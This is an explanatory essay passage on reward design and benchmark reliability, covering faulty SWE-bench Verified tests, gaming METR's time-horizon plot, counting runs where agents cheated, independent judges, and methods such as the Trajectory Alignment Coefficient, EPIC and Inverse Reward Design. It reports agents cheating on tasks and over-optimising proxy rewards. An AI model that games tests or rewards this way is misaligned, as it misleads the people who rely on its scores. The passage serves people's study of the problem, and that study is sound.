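An audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 looks much worse for the benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The two results can both be right, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems where faulty tests were most likely. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, had once been confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench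 Verified* page.

Faulty tests make high scores harder to interpret. If the tests for 82 problems reject many correct solutions, an agent that solved every problem correctly might score well below 100%. An agent could score higher by remembering the particular solutions that the tests expect. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a difference of a few points between top scores may reflect memory more than skill.

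Having few test items can cause a similar problem. METR also publishes models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar topics, perhaps without intending to, and each extra success would add about 7 percentage points to the success rate in that range.

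The result also depends on how evaluators count runs in which the model cheated. For this reason, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

A simpler example shows why the choice matters. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, but cheats on 30 of those 70:

| Treatment of the 30 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 70% |
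| Leave them out | 57% (40 of 70) |
| Count them as failures | 40% |

Leaving the runs out assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. Agents may cheat most on the tasks they can't do honestly, in which case 57% is too high. In its 2025 study, METR left out several runs in which the agent had found the original human solution online. If researchers publish the number of such runs, readers can calculate all three rates.

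### A judge kept out of training

Researchers can guard against such exploits by keeping one evaluator out of both training and selection, and using it only to check the finished agent. The evaluator may be a person, a hidden set of tests or another model. It can catch an exploit if it measures something that the training reward missed, as Assistax's human-preference reward did for the robot that scratched too hard.

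An evaluator isn't independent just because it is a separate program. In the BIRD experiments, two of the systems chose between candidates using the same language model that had written the reward functions. The model looked at 20 still frames from each of several attempts. Its ratings also became less accurate as policies improved, although a designer relies on the judge most when all the remaining candidates look good. For high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

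Some of the model's evidence was also faulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the model rated clips in which the camera angle hid whether the policy had done its task. People noticed and made new clips. An evaluator needs to see the outcome that matters, so a judge of an itch-scratching robot should get the contact force as well as the video.

Human review is slow, but a random sample can reveal common problems. If 5% of an agent's apparent successes are false, a reviewer who checks 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided that she recognises it. It also makes sense to review the highest-scoring episodes, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. The BIRD study gives little support for rechecking only the cases in which the first reviewer felt unsure. Ratings given with low confidence were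 no less accurate than those given with medium confidence, although the differences were small and uncertain.

### Comparing the reward with human rankings

A designer can also check a reward function before training on it. Knox's crash test checks whether the function ranks two outcomes the way everyone would. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) extends that idea to a longer ranking and uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to score how closely the reward function agrees with it.

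A person compares pairs of episodes, or pairs of gambles over episodes, and says which of each pair is better. The reward function ranks the same pairs by their expected returns. Let P be the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree. Let X be the number of pairs tied only according to the reward, and Y the number tied only according to the person. The coefficient is

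(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

The coefficient is 1 when the reward's ranking fully agrees with a person's and −1 when it completely reverses it. Muslimani and her co-authors give the example of a driving reward of 10 for arriving and −50 for crashing. This reward ranks a car that crashes on one drive in ten above a parked car. A person would probably prefer the parked car but agree with the reward about the other five of the six pairs. With five agreements and one disagreement, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

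That example also shows a weakness of the coefficient, which is that it counts all pairs equally. A value of 0.67 makes the reward seem mostly sound, but the one pair it gets wrong is about whether the car should accept a 10% chance of crashing. Designers should look at which pairs disagree as well as how many.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the episodes in each pair have the same distribution of starting states, because it then shifts both expected returns equally. (The proof covers tasks that never end. In tasks with episodes, the designer has to handle the final potential correctly.) So the coefficient doesn't penalise a harmless shaping term, but it can detect a harmful one if the ranking includes the right episode.

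The robot example shows why that condition matters. Suppose a designer ranks Robot A first, a robot that stops halfway second, and a robot that never moves third. With the one-sided bonus, their returns are 18, 4 and 0, so the coefficient is 1. She then adds Robot B and ranks it last because it wears out its motors for nothing. Robot B's return is 50, the highest of the four, so the two rankings now differ on three of the six pairs and the coefficient falls to 0. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including episodes with clearly different behaviour, which they generate by partly training agents on different reward functions. That helps, but an agent that trains for longer may still find behaviour that nobody ranked.

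They tested the coefficient with 11 people with reinforcement learning experience, again using the food-and-water grid. Participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions after seeing an expert's ranking of 12 episodes. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The expert's ranking actually came from the true score, the number of steps without hunger, so the experiment shows that the coefficient helps people use a correct ranking. It doesn't test what happens when the expert is unsure or mistaken.

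A later study used a harder task and a real person's judgements. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see which episodes an expert preferred and what return each episode earned under the current weights. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on their reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

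The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The group without the coefficient averaged 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's reward function worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The coefficient saved little work, since people who saw it still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

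### Learning a reward from the rankings

Muslimani and her colleagues therefore also tried to learn the weights automatically. The coefficient itself is awkward to optimise because it changes only when a pair switches order. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two episodes under the learned reward, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if the person preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steeply. With α = 1, a pair contributes about −0.995 if the episode the person rejected scores 3 points higher, and almost exactly −1 if it scores 30 points higher. With cross-entropy, the usual training method, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to this gap, from about 3 to 30. A few mislabelled pairs therefore have much less influence under Soft-TAC,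 but so does a correct label when the learned reward is badly wrong about that pair.

In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Soft-TAC learned a much larger weight for progress along the track than cross-entropy did (7.0 against 0.5), and its agents lapped about 7 seconds faster on average. They were also about 5 seconds faster than agents trained on the game's default reward. On the landing task, Soft-TAC's agents succeeded 70% of the time and cross-entropy's 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents trained on the task's original reward function succeeded 100% of the time.

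For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on Soft-TAC's rewards earned a true return of about 1,011, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward. The preferences came from people's ratings, so some of the shortfall may reflect what those people cared about. Still, a reward learned from human comparisons is another proxy, and it can be over-optimised just like the reward models used for language models.

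### The distance between two rewards

Sometimes a designer already has a trusted reward function and wants to know how far a new one departs from it. Simply comparing their values would be misleading, because potential-based shaping can change every value without changing the best policy. In 2021, Adam Gleave and four co-authors introduced EPIC, a measure of distance that ignores such shaping. It first converts each reward function R into a standard form:

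C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states drawn at random from the same distribution, and A is a random action. The expectation estimates how rewarding the states at the start and end of the step are and removes that from R. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the expectation contains the same term with its sign reversed. The average potentials left in the expectation cancel each other, so the shaping disappears.

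EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the distance, because it doesn't affect the correlation.

BIRD used EPIC to test whether language models gradually rediscover the reference reward. On Meta-World, the reward functions from three of the four systems tested had a distance of about 0.2 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random reward functions. But between the first and last rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and it rose in 10. The distance also had almost no correlation with the score (−0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on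 MuJoCo).

This result makes sense because the EPIC distance compares the rewards that two functions assign to individual steps, while the score also depends on what an agent can learn from them in the available time. The foraging agent in Singh and colleagues' maze did best with a reward that bore little resemblance to its fitness. EPIC is therefore a poor predictor of how well training will go.

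EPIC measures how far a reward function is from a trusted one, so it can't detect a fault in the trusted one. A reward function at a distance of 0 from HumanoidBench's would also reward a humanoid for hopping backwards. Muslimani and her co-authors point out that EPIC can't be used in most design work, because nobody has a trusted reward yet. The comparison also depends on which steps it uses. The BIRD researchers took theirs from competent policies, and a competent robot on its way to the goal never steps back, so a comparison based on its steps could easily miss the fault in the one-sided bonus.

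### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) changes how the agent interprets a reward function, whereas the methods so far help people check one. Designers usually have particular situations in mind when they write a reward, so the agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations and remain uncertain about what the designer would want in others.

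"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Its designer tests it on maps with only dirt, grass and targets, so she never thinks about lava. A reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps as the one she wrote. The agent therefore can't infer from her reward whether she is indifferent to lava or forgot it.

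The method makes this precise with probabilities. It assumes that a designer with true reward R* is more likely to write a reward R̃ if training on R̃ gives good results by the standard of R*:

P(R̃ | R*) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of an agent that optimises R̃ in the training environment)

A larger β means the agent trusts the designer's skill more. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she wrote. The exact calculation is usually impractical because it requires working out how an agent would behave under every reward she might have written, so the paper uses approximations.

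Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it earns 20 for arriving and loses 1 per step. The direct route takes 6 steps, 2 of them on lava, and the safe route takes 10. The robot considers three equally likely values for a step on lava:

| Value of a step on lava | Direct route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 24 | 10 |
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| −5 | 4 | 10 |

The direct route earns 14 points on average and the safe route earns 10, so a robot that maximised its expected return would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the safe route because it can't earn less than 10.

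"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps where lava covered 5% of the squares in the test but none in training. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the robots received 50 sensor readings instead of a label for each type of ground. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and targets. The robots that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target. For inverse reward design, the calculation was harder because it relied on training behaviour that depended on the classifier's labels, which aren't a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings.

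In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the ground during training but conflicting readings of some new squares. Robots that took the reward literally often went to squares that only one sensor identified as a target, while robots that used inverse reward design tended to choose a target that both sensors identified.

A drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids good surprises too. If the unfamiliar squares held gold instead of lava, the table would be the same and the robot would still go around them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and their experiments considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. They chose the written rewards themselves or at random, and left studies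 with human designers to later work.

Inverse reward design is hard to apply to shaped rewards mainly because it assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the training environment, and looks for mistakes that appear only elsewhere. The one-sided bonus violates this assumption because it leads to dithering in the environment the designer wrote it for. An agent that trusted her skill would conclude that she probably wanted it to dither. Designers therefore need to test a reward in its training environment before an agent can safely use it as evidence of what they want.
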